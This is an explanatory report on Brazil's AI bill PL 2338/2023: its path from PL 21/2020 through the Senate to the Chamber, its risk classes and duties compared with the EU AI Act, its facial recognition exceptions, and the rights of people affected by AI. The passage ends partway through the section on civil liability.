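# Celina Bottino on Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, and how the bill would regulate

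## Celina Bottino and the path from PL 21/2020 to PL 2338/2023

PL 2338/2023 is a bill that would give Brazil its first general law on artificial intelligence. (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, Portuguese for "bill", and the figures are its number and year.) It would ban some uses of AI, put extra duties on others according to the harm they could do, and give rights to the people those systems affect. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, where it was still under discussion in October 2026. The Chamber had passed an earlier and much less strict bill, PL 21/2020, in 2021, and much of the dispute over the new bill is about whether the earlier one took the right approach.

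Celina Bottino is a Brazilian human rights lawyer who works on technology. She works at the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), a research institute that tried to change the bill while the Senate was rewriting it.

### Bottino's career and public statements

Bottino studied law at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro and has a master's degree in human rights from Harvard. According to her biography on Platform.coop, a website about cooperatively owned digital platforms, she has been a researcher at Human Rights Watch in New York, a supervisor at the human rights clinic of Fundação Getulio Vargas in Rio (FGV Rio), and an adviser to Harvard's human rights clinic. The biography lists her as project director at ITS Rio and as an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. It is undated, so she may no longer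 hold the ITS Rio post.

Web and news searches for Bottino's name turned up no article, interview or testimony by her on PL 21/2020 or PL 2338/2023. She may still have spoken about them, since both houses held long series of hearings and such searches could easily miss a remark in a transcript. The searches did turn up a technical note that ITS Rio sent to the Senate in May 2024, but it names no author, so it is evidence of the institute's position rather than hers.

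### The lighter bill

Eduardo Bismarck, a deputy from the state of Ceará, wrote PL 21/2020. Congresso em Foco, a news site that covers Congress, described it as a set of guidelines for AI and a legal definition of the term. The bill relied mainly on principles, including non-discrimination, transparency and security. It left much of the detail to self-regulation by companies, and public authorities were to add specific rules only where strictly necessary.

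Luisa Canziani, the bill's rapporteur (the member who reports on a bill and usually rewrites it), defended it on the Chamber floor as a selection of the best that other countries had tried. One could argue for so light a law on the grounds that AI changes faster than statutes do, and that detailed duties cost a young company more, relative to its size, than they cost a large one. Brazil also already had a consumer code and, since 2018, a general data protection law (the LGPD), and both apply to companies that use AI.

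A principle of non-discrimination requires that a bank's credit-scoring system not disfavour applicants because of their race, but it does not specify what the bank has to test, what records it has to keep, or which authority will ask to see them. A report by CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, cites the judgement that PL 21/2020 took "a very light touch and minimalistic approach" and was vague on risk assessment and oversight. In the same report, Yasmin Curzi, a professor at FGV's law school in Rio, recalls that the bill "was really favoured by the industry" and that civil society pushed back because it lacked accountability and due process.

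Some of the critics first tried to amend the bill. Bruno Bioni, founder of the digital rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil, spoke at a hearing of the Chamber's science and technology committee. The organisation then submitted a paper, *Nota Técnica* (2021), which ended with a table of alternative wording for the deputies to adopt.

Oliveira Neto made the complaint more systematically in a dissertation at the University of Brasília. He scored five Brazilian and international AI instruments against the theory of responsive regulation, in which a regulator starts with persuasion and self-regulation and reserves penalties for those who do not comply. PL 21/2020 scored badly on one of his two indices because it leaned too heavily on self-regulation. A 2020 resolution of the National Council of Justice, which oversees Brazil's courts, also scored badly because it relied mostly on commands and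 controls. PL 2338/2023 scored as exemplary on both indices and was the only one of the five that fitted the theory overall.

The indices measure fit with one theory of regulation, and a bill with graduated duties was always likely to score higher on them than a statement of principles, so the newer bill's higher score does not prove that it would work better. The finding that PL 21/2020 had the bottom rung of the ladder and not much above it is more useful than the ranking.

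### The jurists' commission and the Senate

PL 21/2020 still needed the Senate's approval, and two other AI bills, PL 5.051/2019 and PL 872/2021, were already pending there. In 2022 the Senate's president created a commission of jurists to deal with all three. According to the Senado Federal's *Relatório Final*, its mandate was to help draft a *substitutivo*, a text that replaces a bill entirely while keeping its place in the legislative queue. In practice the commission could therefore write a new text, although its formal role was to help senators consider the existing bills.

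Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur, according to a 2022 Senado Federal hearing transcript. The eighteen members also included Fabrício da Mota Alves, Victor Marcel Pinheiro and Mariana Valente, whom the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice interviewed about the draft in May 2023. Bioni, who had tried to improve PL 21/2020 in the Chamber, was also a member and helped write its replacement, but Bottino did not sit on the commission.

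The commission opened its public hearings on 28 April 2022 with a session on what AI is and how to classify it, according to the Senado Federal (2022) transcript. It delivered its final report that December. Outside experts cannot introduce legislation in Brazil, so Rodrigo Pacheco, the Senate's president, introduced the draft under his own name in May 2023 as PL 2338/2023.

Comparisons with Europe recur throughout the debate. *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence* (Mendes and Kira, 2023) compares the Brazilian bill with the EU AI Act, on which European negotiators reached political agreement on 8 December 2023. The jurists' draft was by then a year old, so they had the European proposal to work from but not the finished law.

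On 15 August 2023 the Senate agreed to create a temporary committee, the CTIA, to examine the new bill together with the three older ones, according to RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*. The committee took almost sixteen months, although a Senado Federal transcript gives its time limit as 120 days.

### ITS Rio's intervention of May 2024

Senator Eduardo Gomes, the CTIA's rapporteur, published a substitute text on 24 April 2024. ITS Rio finished its reply, *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024), on 8 May, and complained in it about the short deadline. The institute objected to how the text graded risk and asked for much wider consultation. It also wanted a different structure, with separate parts on competition, controlling risks and promoting innovation.

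The competition part is the most distinctive. ITS Rio complained that the substitute contained nothing on market concentration and very little on jobs. It took its account of the risks from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority: companies that control essential inputs for large AI models can deny them to rivals, big operators can use their existing position to limit competition in how models reach customers, and partnerships between the main players can entrench their power along the whole supply chain. ITS Rio did not think Brazil could simply copy the EU's rules for digital "gatekeepers", because those rules address platforms whose power comes from controlling access to content, and power in AI has other sources. It proposed faster procedures for antitrust agencies and software tools for monitoring AI markets.

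ITS Rio's argument about innovation followed from this. It cited a European impact assessment for the estimate that high-risk uses of AI consume 4 to 5% of available investment. Start-ups, unlike large companies, cannot spread such a cost over many products, so successful ones would sell themselves to large companies and university ventures might never begin. The argument is plausible, but the figure gives it only limited support. An average share of investment does not show how much of the cost is fixed, and only the fixed part would hurt small companies more than big ones.

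ITS Rio was more concrete about regulatory sandboxes, which are trials in which companies test a product under a regulator's supervision. Article 46 of the substitute allowed authorities to authorise sandboxes. The EU AI Act, by contrast, obliges each member state to have at least one. ITS Rio proposed wording that changed "may" to "must", required the competent authority to fund at least one sandbox, and gave small companies and start-ups priority access. It justified the priority rule by citing the OECD's observation that sandboxes are selective by nature, since regulators have limited money and time. Without such a rule, the places could go to companies that already have experience dealing with regulators.

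The remaining proposal concerned research. The substitute exempted testing, development and research only until a system reached the market. ITS Rio wanted the exemption to continue after that if the system kept an exclusively scientific purpose, which is how it read the European law. The proposal would probably change less than the institute suggested, because few products on sale have such a purpose.

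These positions do not fully match either side of the debate over PL 21/2020. ITS Rio was close to that bill's supporters in worrying about rules that fix too much in advance. The note cites a 2024 ruling in which Brazil's federal audit court raised a related concern, warning that the two main AI bills in Congress could put innovation at risk. But ITS Rio also wanted the state to do more about market power than the substitute required, so it was not arguing for self-regulation.

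### The Senate vote

Business opposition helped slow the CTIA's work. Brasil de Fato, a left-wing newspaper, named the National Confederation of Industry, Google and Meta among those resisting the bill. It also reported that the committee was about to resume its analysis in early December 2024 after months of suspension. Gomes had presented another version on 28 November.

The bill then moved quickly. Senators had proposed nearly 200 amendments. The party blocs reached an agreement, the CTIA approved the text, and the full Senate passed it under an urgency procedure on 10 December, as Brasil de Fato (2024) reported. The committee's vote was symbolic, meaning nobody recorded how each senator voted. The vote is good evidence of a deal between party leaders, but we can infer little from it about how much support each part of the text had.

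### The Chamber

The bill took three months to move from the Senate to the Chamber. The Senate sent it on 17 March 2025, according to its record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). In May the Chamber set up a special committee to examine the bill, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a deputy from Paraíba, as rapporteur and Luisa Canziani as chair. Canziani had been the rapporteur of PL 21/2020, the lighter bill that PL 2338/2023 displaced, and its chief defender in 2021. She opened the hearing of 16 September 2025, which Carneiro and Fernandes (2025), two of the Chamber's legislative consultants, summarised in *Informação Técnica*.

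The committee missed the deadline for its final report, which was the end of that year according to Data Privacy Brasil's *Regulation Won’t Hold Back AI Innovation in Brazil*, written after a June hearing. On 9 June 2026 Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro was still writing his report, according to O Dia's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (2026). Motta also made a vote conditional on agreement with the Senate.

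That condition makes sense under Brazil's constitution. If the Chamber passes the Senate text unchanged, the bill goes to the president to sign or veto. If the Chamber amends it, the bill returns to the Senate, which makes the final decision on the amendments. The Senate could therefore reject changes that deputies make without first reaching an agreement with the senators.

In July Congress postponed the vote again, until after the October general elections, the trade site Startupi reported in *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). It noted that companies faced both a regulatory vacuum and strict requirements from Brazil's electoral court for the 2026 campaign. César (2026), in *Congresso entra em recesso*, expected Congress to take up its pending business from November, after the run-off.

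The argument continued during the campaign. Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026) reported that experts and government representatives at a debate on 3 August called for a law that would protect journalism and copyright without blocking innovation. Ribeiro was still the rapporteur later that month, when PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) reported his view that Brazil must not miss its opportunity in the new digital economy.

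The latest official account of the bill's status, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (1 October 2026), described it as under discussion in the Chamber, together with 37 attached proposals. News searches covering November and early December found no report from Ribeiro and no vote. The newly elected Chamber takes office in February 2027. Under the Chamber's rules, a bill from the Senate survives the change of legislature but a temporary committee does not, so if the deputies do not vote before then, a new committee or the full house will have to continue the work.

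## How the bill sorts AI systems by risk, and what it takes from the EU

Bottino has no statement on record about the bill's risk classes or their European model, but ITS Rio does. In a May 2024 note, ITS Rio told the Senate that the bill follows a version of the European law, and asked senators to drop the idea of fixing risk classes in advance.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of Brazilian digital rights groups, calls the approach behind these classes asymmetric because it places the heaviest duties on whoever creates the highest risks to fundamental rights. The bill mostly assigns risk according to how a system is used, so only basic duties apply to a language model that suggests recipes, but many more apply if an employer uses the same model to choose staff.

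If a supermarket chain buys software to score job applications and shows its recruiters only the fifty highest scores, the software company is the developer and the chain is the deployer (*aplicador*) under Article 4 of the Senate text. A reseller between them would be a distributor.

### Preliminary assessment and classification

The procedure starts with a preliminary assessment, in which a company works out its system's risk class. Article 13 of the 2023 text required suppliers to do this for every system before anyone sold or used it. Under Article 12 of the Senate text, a company "may" carry out the assessment, which then counts in its favour as good practice. ITS Rio's *Matriz comparada de obrigações* (2025), a table of the duties in the Senate text and the EU AI Act, lists Article 12 as a duty. But the voluntary reading fits the rest of the bill better, because Article 29 separately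 requires developers of generative and general-purpose models to make a preliminary assessment, a rule that would hardly be needed if Article 12 already bound everyone.

The supermarket chain gains little by skipping this step, because the bill itself lists recruitment as high risk. The change matters more for borderline systems, such as a chatbot that answers applicants' questions and also notes which of them seem keen. Somebody has to decide whether that chatbot is evaluating candidates, and a regulator who asks later may find no record of the reasoning.

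Article 13 of the Senate text bans uses that carry excessive risk. The 2023 text had already banned manipulation that leads people to harm themselves, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, and social scoring by public authorities. The Senate added autonomous weapons and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. It also banned using personality traits or past behaviour to predict who will commit a crime, which the 2023 text had allowed as a high-risk use.

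Every version of the bill allows AI to score job applications but classifies this use as high-risk. Article 14 of the Senate text lists the recruitment, screening and evaluation of candidates, as well as decisions on promotion and dismissal. It also lists uses in education, health, essential services, the courts, border control and self-driving vehicles. Credit scoring had its own entry in the 2023 text, but this was later removed. A mid-2024 draft added the automated production and distribution of online content, but the Senate removed it before the vote. Article 15 lets the supervisory authorities add uses to the list according to how likely and how serious the harm is.

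### Extra duties and the algorithmic impact assessment

Article 18 divides the extra duties between the supermarket chain and the software company. The chain has to keep documentation, check the results for discrimination, record its reliability tests, and document how much human supervision the software gets. It must also take measures against bias and provide the information people need to interpret the scores. The software company has a parallel list of duties that covers the system's whole life cycle, including its accuracy and robustness.

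Article 25 also requires an algorithmic impact assessment before the system reaches the market. The supermarket chain might run last year's applications through the software and compare how many men and women reach the top fifty. If the software marks down gaps in employment, and so rejects many women who took time off to raise children, the chain would record the finding, have the scoring changed and test it again. It might be unable to run the same test for race because it never asked applicants about theirs.

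The companies must share the assessment with the authorities, report unexpected risks and warn the people affected (Article 25), and update the study periodically (Article 26). The conclusions must be published (Article 28). These outside checks matter because the companies assess themselves, and a company that has already paid for the software has a reason to find it acceptable. The 2023 text tried to address this by requiring the team that made the assessment to be functionally independent.

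The bill nearly lost this duty in December 2023, when Senator Marcos Pontes proposed a text without impact assessments, governance measures or the chapter on rights. Mendes and Kira called the assessments "the foundation of any risk-based approach". The hiring example supports their point, because without a test, the chain would not learn from the high-risk classification that the software rejects mothers.

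### General-purpose models

The jurists finished their draft within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and the 2023 text had little on models that can serve many purposes. It only required suppliers of these models to include in the preliminary assessment the purposes they had indicated for them.

By May 2024, the data protection authority (ANPD) had proposed amendments to the Senate on foundation models and general-purpose systems. ANPD (2024) also pointed out that the draft's definition of AI did not mention generating content, although the OECD and EU definitions did.

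The Senate text has separate rules for these models, and ITS Rio identifies nine duties in them. Article 29 requires developers to look for expected risks, including systemic ones. Article 30 requires them to describe the model, document their tests and the risks they could not reduce, disclose what data they trained on, and limit energy use. If the supermarket's supplier had built its scoring software on another company's language model, that company would have these duties, and the supplier would still have those in Article 18.

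The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Senate text has no such threshold. Brazil would therefore avoid relying on a number that could soon be out of date, but developers would be less certain about when their models count as posing systemic risk.

### Supervision and penalties

The 2023 text left the government to designate one competent authority (Article 32). The Senate replaced that single authority with a network, the National System for AI Regulation and Governance (Article 45). Existing regulators supervise AI in their own sectors, while the ANPD coordinates the network and covers activities that have no regulator. A good reason for the change is that a health regulator, for example, already knows what a diagnostic device does. The drawback is that two regulators may interpret the same duty differently,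 and the ANPD then has to reconcile their interpretations.

Recruitment does not fit this design well. When ITS Rio matched each high-risk use to a sector body, the closest match it found for hiring was the Federal Council of Administration, which oversees a profession. The supermarket chain would probably answer to the ANPD itself.

Congress may still use a different law to decide how AI is supervised. CGI.br, the committee that steers internet policy in Brazil, has published technical notes on both PL 2338/2023 and PL 6.237/2025, a newer bill on AI governance. The Chamber has not published its own text of PL 2338/2023. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, warns companies in its guide to the Senate version that the rules may still change.

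Both the 2023 text (Article 36) and the Senate text (Article 50) allow fines of up to 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million per infraction. They also allow warnings, publication of the offence, exclusion from regulatory sandboxes and suspension of the system. A company with R$1 billion in Brazilian revenue could be fined up to R$20 million per infraction. For a very large company, the cap makes the fine a much smaller share of revenue, so an order to suspend the system could hurt it more. The EU's maximum fine for breaches of high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so it has no fixed cap.

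### How much of this is European

Ana Frazão, a member of the jurists' commission that drafted the bill, acknowledges the "inspiration received from the European AI Act" in her account of the risk classes, *Regulation of artificial intelligence in Brazil* (2024). Corrêa Neto, Corrêa and Bollmann (2025), in *Between Innovation and Risk*, also found significant convergence between the bill and the EU act, since both treat risk proportionally and make fundamental rights central.

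The drafters answer the charge of copying by saying that they use those classes differently. Laura Schertel Mendes, the commission's rapporteur, and her co-author Beatriz Kira describe the Brazilian bill as rights-based, and say this is why it has its own liability rules for both suppliers and operators. The EU AI Act, by contrast, builds on product safety law, under which manufacturers show that their goods meet certain requirements before selling them.

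The reply holds up fairly well if we move the supermarket chain to Lisbon. AI used for hiring is high risk there too, but most of the duties would fall on the software company, which would have to manage risks, document the system, declare that it conforms to the Act and register it in an EU database. The chain would have to follow the instructions, assign someone to supervise the software, keep its logs and inform staff and applicants. The chain would not have to assess the effect on fundamental rights, because the EU requires this mainly of public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. In São Paulo, the chain would share the duty to make an impact assessment.

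ITS Rio's table shows the same difference across the whole text. It lists 43 duties in the EU AI Act, of which 41 apply to developers and few apply to developers, deployers and distributors alike. It lists 68 duties in the Senate text, of which 34 apply to all three groups, although 14 of those 34 cover only AI in the public sector.

The Brazilian bill is sometimes more permissive than EU law. The EU bans software that infers emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, and the European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment. Under the bill, a Brazilian employer could use such software in video interviews as long as the employer met the duties for high-risk systems.

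Brazil's bill takes its risk classes and much of its list of uses from Europe, but divides the work differently. ITS Rio reports that Gabriele Mazzini, who helped write the original European proposal, said on a visit that the European model would tend not to work in Brazil.

The EU AI Act, which Brazil is borrowing from, has a disputed timetable. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans have applied since February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most high-risk duties, including those on hiring, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. The 2026 date in older comparisons of the two laws may therefore no longer be right.

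### The objection about cost

Industry complains that the bill would impose too many duties on too many systems. The most detailed count comes from ITS Rio, which is not an industry body. It counts 68 duties in the bill, compared with 43 under Europe's rules, though no single company would face all 68. By its table, at most 45 would apply to a private hiring system that does not use generative AI. Of these, 29 would bind the supermarket chain and 37 the software company, and many would bind both.

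Even those numbers are a poor measure of the cost of compliance. The table gives the use of standard icons the same weight as a full impact assessment, and it counts each of the six items that Article 18 requires of deployers as a separate duty. Five of the 68 duties concern copyright, and one is for public bodies to promote the Portuguese language.

*100 IA*, a late-2024 study by ITS Rio, used the bill's June 2024 draft to classify 110 AI applications in use in Brazil and found that 38 of them, or 35%, were potentially high risk. Three of the 38 were for recruiting or managing workers. A similar study of European companies had put the high-risk share at 18%, and the European Commission had expected 10% in its impact assessment.

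ITS Rio found its cases with help from an AI trade association and by searching particular sectors, and it warns that the sample does not reflect the market. Health applications made up 42% of the cases, but that alone does not explain the high result, since about a third of the other applications were also potentially high risk. The European study, however, looked at business functions such as marketing and customer service, so the gap between 35% and 18% may come as much from the choice of cases as from differences between the two laws.

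The study makes a stronger case that the bill's wording is vague. ITS Rio argues that an application that calculates radiation doses for cancer patients and one that helps doctors keep up with the medical literature could both count as helping with diagnosis or treatment. The draft did limit that entry to systems that pose a relevant risk to people's physical and mental integrity, which probably excludes the literature tool, though a small company might still have to pay a lawyer to be sure.

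The government would also face these duties. ITS Rio's *Análise da relação entre o Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* (2025) compared the bill with the 37 immediate actions in the federal AI plan and judged that 20 would probably be high risk. One of them, a R$2.5 million project to transcribe remote medical consultations in the public health system, could trigger all 68 duties, divided among the parties involved. The institute fairly criticizes the plan for budgeting nothing for compliance, but it calls every duty a "brake" and never estimates what one would cost. It also says it chose the more cautious reading when a classification was in doubt, which raises the high-risk count.

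ITS Rio proposes instead that each sector's regulator grade risks periodically, using evidence from systems in use. Its 2024 note argued that legislators should study how likely and how serious the harm is before labelling a use high risk. *100 IA* cites Britain's medical regulator, which proposes to admit some software under supervision and set its risk level afterwards. This could work well for a device whose results a hospital already monitors. It suits hiring less well, because an applicant who never hears back cannot know that software was the reason, so the evidence might not reach a regulator unless the law first required someone to collect it.

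### The exceptions for facial recognition

Civil society groups complain instead that the bill allows too much, and they object most strongly to what it allows the police to do. Brazilian public bodies have used facial recognition since at least 2011 without any general law on it. Article 13 of the Senate text bans real-time biometric identification at a distance in public places, with exceptions. Police could use it in criminal investigations with a judge's prior permission, to find victims and missing people, when there is a grave and imminent threat to life, and to catch people in the act of crimes that carry more than two years in prison. They could also use it to recapture fugitives and carry out arrest warrants.

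The 2023 text was stricter. It required both a judge's authorisation and a separate federal law before police could use the technology, and it had no general exception for arrest warrants. The EU AI Act also requires national legislation and, except in urgent cases, prior authorisation, and it allows searches for suspects only for listed serious crimes.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) brought Senator Gomes its objections on 9 May 2024, together with criminal justice groups and Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Get my face out of your sights"), a campaign to ban facial recognition from policing. André Fernandes, a member of the coalition, told Brasil de Fato that police use of the technology was especially dangerous.

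The best-known figures come from the Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, a network of research groups that monitors policing. It counted 151 arrests made with facial recognition between March and October 2019, more than half of them in the state of Bahia. It could establish race in 42 cases, and in 38 of those (90.5%) the person was Black.

That percentage alone doesn't show that the software was biased. It is based on just over a quarter of the arrests, and about 80% of Bahia's population is Black or mixed-race, groups that Brazilian researchers usually count together. The arrests may also reflect who already had court warrants against them. Another figure from the same research is more relevant to error. At a street festival in Feira de Santana, a city in Bahia, the cameras produced 903 alerts, which led police to make 15 arrests and execute 18 warrants. More than 96% of the alerts led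 to neither, and each of those could have led police to stop the wrong person.

Supporters of the exceptions can answer that police already scan crowds with no specific law to restrain them, so even a ban with exceptions would be an improvement, and that nobody wants to give up a tool that finds missing children. This is a reasonable defence of the exceptions for missing people and threats to life, but a much weaker one of the exception for arrest warrants. A camera looking for one wanted person has to scan everyone who walks past, and there are always warrants outstanding, so a police force could cite that exception to keep its cameras running every day, much as it does now.

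## What the bill gives to people affected by AI

The chapter on rights is the part of PL 2338/2023 closest to Bottino's field, human rights law, but she has made no known statement about it. The chapter protects affected people, whom the Senate text defines as anyone an AI system affects directly or indirectly. A job applicant rejected by software therefore has rights under the bill even without having used the software.

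### The six rights

*Bill of Law No. 2.338/23*, Campos Thomaz Advogados' English version of the 2023 text, lists six rights in Article 5: information, explanation, contestation, human participation in decisions, non-discrimination and privacy. These rights applied to AI systems of every risk class, but people could contest a decision or ask for human review only if the decision had relevant legal effects or a significant impact on their interests.

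The Senate instead divided the rights by the system's risk class. In the December 2024 text from Brazil's National Congress (2024), three of the rights apply to every system (Article 5) and the other three apply only to high-risk systems (Article 6).

| Right | 2023 text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Every system, before use | Every system except those used only for cybersecurity and cyberdefence |
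| Explanation | Every system, within 15 days, extendable once | High risk only, within a "reasonable" period |
| Contestation | Decisions with legal effects or significant impact | High risk only |
| Human review | Decisions with legal effects or significant impact, unless impossible | High risk only, depending on context, risk and the state of the art |
| Non-discrimination | Every system | Every system |
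| Privacy | Every system | Every system |

A good argument for narrowing the right to an explanation is that Article 8 of the 2023 text covered any "decision, forecast or recommendation", so a film-streaming service might have had to explain its suggestions to each subscriber who asked. The federal government has also defended graded rights. In *PL 2338/2023*, Marina Pita's slides for the Chamber's committee, an official of the presidency's communications secretariat credited the Senate text with protecting rights according to the degree of risk.

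The bill gives less protection to people seriously harmed by a system that is not on its high-risk list. Credit scoring is off the list, so someone who cannot get a loan would have to argue that credit is an "essential" private service, a category still on the list, to be entitled to an explanation.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025) accepts that rights should vary with risk, but proposes applying the rights in Article 6 to any system, whether or not it is on the list, once someone demonstrates danger or actual damage. This would help the loan applicant, who knows about the refusal, more than people who need the explanation to find out whether the system harmed them.

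The rights that still cover every system also became narrower. The 2023 text required companies to tell people, before they used a system, what kinds of decisions it made, what part humans played, which categories of personal data it used, and what security and anti-discrimination measures were in place. It also required notice to anyone exposed to emotion recognition. The Senate text mainly requires companies to tell people, with standard icons, that they are dealing with an automated system. Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants the bill to also require information about a system's capabilities and limitations, and to let people refuse the use of their data for training.

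The change to non-discrimination is easier to miss because it is in a definition. Under the 2023 text, a neutral-looking criterion that disadvantaged a group counted as indirect discrimination unless it had a reasonable and legitimate justification. Under the Senate text, it counts only if the criterion is itself "abusive or unlawful", which is nearly circular. In the case of the hiring software that marks down gaps in employment, the employer could defend the criterion under the 2023 text by justifying it. Under the Senate text, the rejected mothers would probably have to show what is unlawful about it.

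Workers also lost some protections. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) reports that the Senate's rapporteur removed rules on mass layoffs and on workers' part in impact assessments after requests from the National Confederation of Industry. Brasil de Fato adds that a guarantee of human review for automated decisions about workers was also removed. That removal has a limited effect because Article 6 still gives a right to human review for high-risk uses, which include employment decisions.

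### A refusal of emergency aid

Suppose a cleaner loses her job in March and applies for emergency aid in April. An automated check refuses her because a federal database still lists her former employer. Brazil ran similar checks in 2020, when Dataprev, a state technology company, compared applications for pandemic aid with government records.

Her first difficulty is that the check may not count as AI under the bill. The Senate text defines an AI system as one that infers from data how to produce a result, and a fixed rule that refuses everyone with a current employer arguably infers nothing. The 2023 definition included approaches based on logic, so it gave her a stronger argument that the check is AI. If the check is ordinary software, the bill does not help her, even if the data is wrong.

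If the agency instead uses a model that estimates whether applicants are really unemployed, she is in a stronger position, because Article 14 lists eligibility for public assistance as high risk. The agency might reply that its model performs only a "restricted procedural task", which the same article exempts, but that is hard to argue when the check leads to a refusal.

She would start with the agency, since it is the deployer. It would have to tell her that the check was automated, explain the refusal in simple language free of charge, and let her contest it. Article 23 also requires public bodies that use high-risk systems to have a competent official explain and review decisions, and it extends this duty to companies that run public services. If a contractor built the model, the agency could ask the contractor for the technical information needed to answer her.

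The 2023 text included its own right to correct data (Article 9), while the Senate text relies on the one already in the LGPD. Another public body may hold the wrong entry, or the error may have started with an employer who never reported her dismissal. She may therefore have to get the record corrected in one place and have the refusal reopened in another.

Trade secrecy could limit the explanation she receives. Article 6 requires "sufficient, adequate and intelligible" information but protects commercial and industrial secrets, and leaves the details to later regulation. A contractor might have a plausible reason to withhold how its model weighs fifty variables, but a much weaker one to withhold the fact that a database lists her as employed, which is all she needs. Article 8 of the 2023 text would have settled this by requiring the agency to disclose the data it used and where they came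 from.

The Senate replaced the 15-day limit for explanations with a reasonable period, and the competent authority will set deadlines according to the complexity of the system and the size of the organisation. Emergency aid may last only a few months, so a slow explanation could reach her after the payments have ended.

Article 6 does not say that a human reviewer must look at new evidence, such as the applicant's dismissal papers. An official who opens the same screen, sees the same outdated entry and confirms the refusal has carried out a human review of a sort. The 2023 text was more exact. Where human review was impossible, the operator had to reanalyse the decision in light of the person's arguments and repair any damage. The 2023 text also called for supervisors of high-risk systems to know about the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and to be able to reverse that output.

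Article 8 of the Senate text contains a broader exception, which waives human supervision of a high-risk system if supervision is demonstrably impossible or would take disproportionate effort, as long as the company or agency adopts effective alternatives. A separate clause makes all the Article 6 rights depend on the state of the art. Zanatta and Rielli identify that clause and trade secrecy as the two limits on these rights.

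Coalizão Direitos na Rede would delete the state-of-the-art clause and keep any system that does not allow human supervision off the market. This seems right for benefit decisions, because an agency should not automate refusals it cannot explain. But the proposal goes too far as a general rule, because a literal reading might ban emergency braking in self-driving cars, which has to act faster than a person can intervene.

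If the agency still refuses her, Article 11 lets her go to the competent authority or the courts. It also allows collective action, which may be more useful than her own complaint because a database that has her job wrong probably has many other people's jobs wrong too. A single case could force the agency to recheck them all.

### What the LGPD and European law already provide

Even without the bill, the cleaner has one remedy under Article 20 of the LGPD, which lets people request a review of decisions that rest solely on automated processing of their personal data and affect their interests. The article covers ordinary software as well as AI, is not limited to high-risk uses, and expressly includes decisions about credit profiles. The organisation must also give clear information about its criteria on request, subject to trade secrets. If it withholds this information as a trade secret,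 the ANPD may audit the processing for discrimination.

But the LGPD does not require a person to do the review. The original 2018 text did, until a provisional measure removed the requirement later that year. Congress tried to restore human review in 2019, but the president vetoed it. An agency could therefore respond to the cleaner by running her application through the same check again.

Article 20's other weakness is the word "solely". If an official clicks "confirm" on every refusal the software suggests, the agency can say that a human made the decision and the article does not apply. The bill closes much of this gap for high-risk systems because its rights cover recommendations and predictions as well as decisions.

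The EU AI Act gives individuals less than the bill does. When a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, Article 86 entitles them to a clear explanation of the decision's main elements and the part a high-risk system played in it. This right covers most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including public benefits. People can also complain to a market surveillance authority, but the Act gives them no right to have a human reconsider the decision.

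The Brazilian bill would put the rights to explanation, contestation and human review in one chapter, and they would apply even when a decision is not fully automated. Europeans get such rights mostly from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. When it allows these decisions for a contract or with consent, people can obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Comparing the bill with the EU's AI Act alone therefore makes Europeans look less protected than they are.

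### The Pontes text

The Senate came close to having no such chapter. The December 2023 alternative by Senator Marcos Pontes, a former science minister, left it out.

The argument for leaving out the chapter on rights is that it overlaps with the LGPD and the consumer code. A second set of rights would give companies two procedures for one complaint, and perhaps two authorities to answer to. A small company might decide that a useful product was not worth the trouble. These concerns are reasonable, and the Senate text does little to explain how a request under Article 6 fits with one under the LGPD.

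But the existing laws leave gaps in cases like the cleaner's. The consumer code may not help her, because she is not buying anything from the agency, and the LGPD does not guarantee that a human will look at her papers. Without the chapter, she would depend on a regulator to notice the faulty check and act. Pontes's text would also have removed much of what Mendes and Kira think sets the bill apart from the European law.

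Some on the business side also wanted more than a minimal law. In January 2024, CIPL, a policy centre with corporate members, praised the bill's risk-based approach, grounded in organisational accountability (CIPL, 2024). It was praising the duties on companies rather than individual rights, but Pontes had proposed dropping many of those duties too.

Pontes returned to the subject in 2024 with amendments 59 and 60. According to the Senado Federal, they concerned human supervision and the rights of people affected by AI that is high risk or has relevant legal effects. The Senate kept the chapter in the text it passed.

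### Who pays for the damage

To be compensated for three months without money, the cleaner needs the rules on civil liability, because an explanation does not compensate her. The Senate changed those rules more than it changed the list of rights.

The 2023 text set its own liability rules. It made suppliers and operators of high-risk systems strictly liable, so they had to pay for damage to the extent they had contributed to it, even if they had taken all reasonable care. For other systems, the company was presumed to be at fault unless it proved otherwise (Article 27). A company could avoid liability by proving that it had not supplied or used the system, or that the victim, a third party or an outside event was entirely to blame (Article 28).

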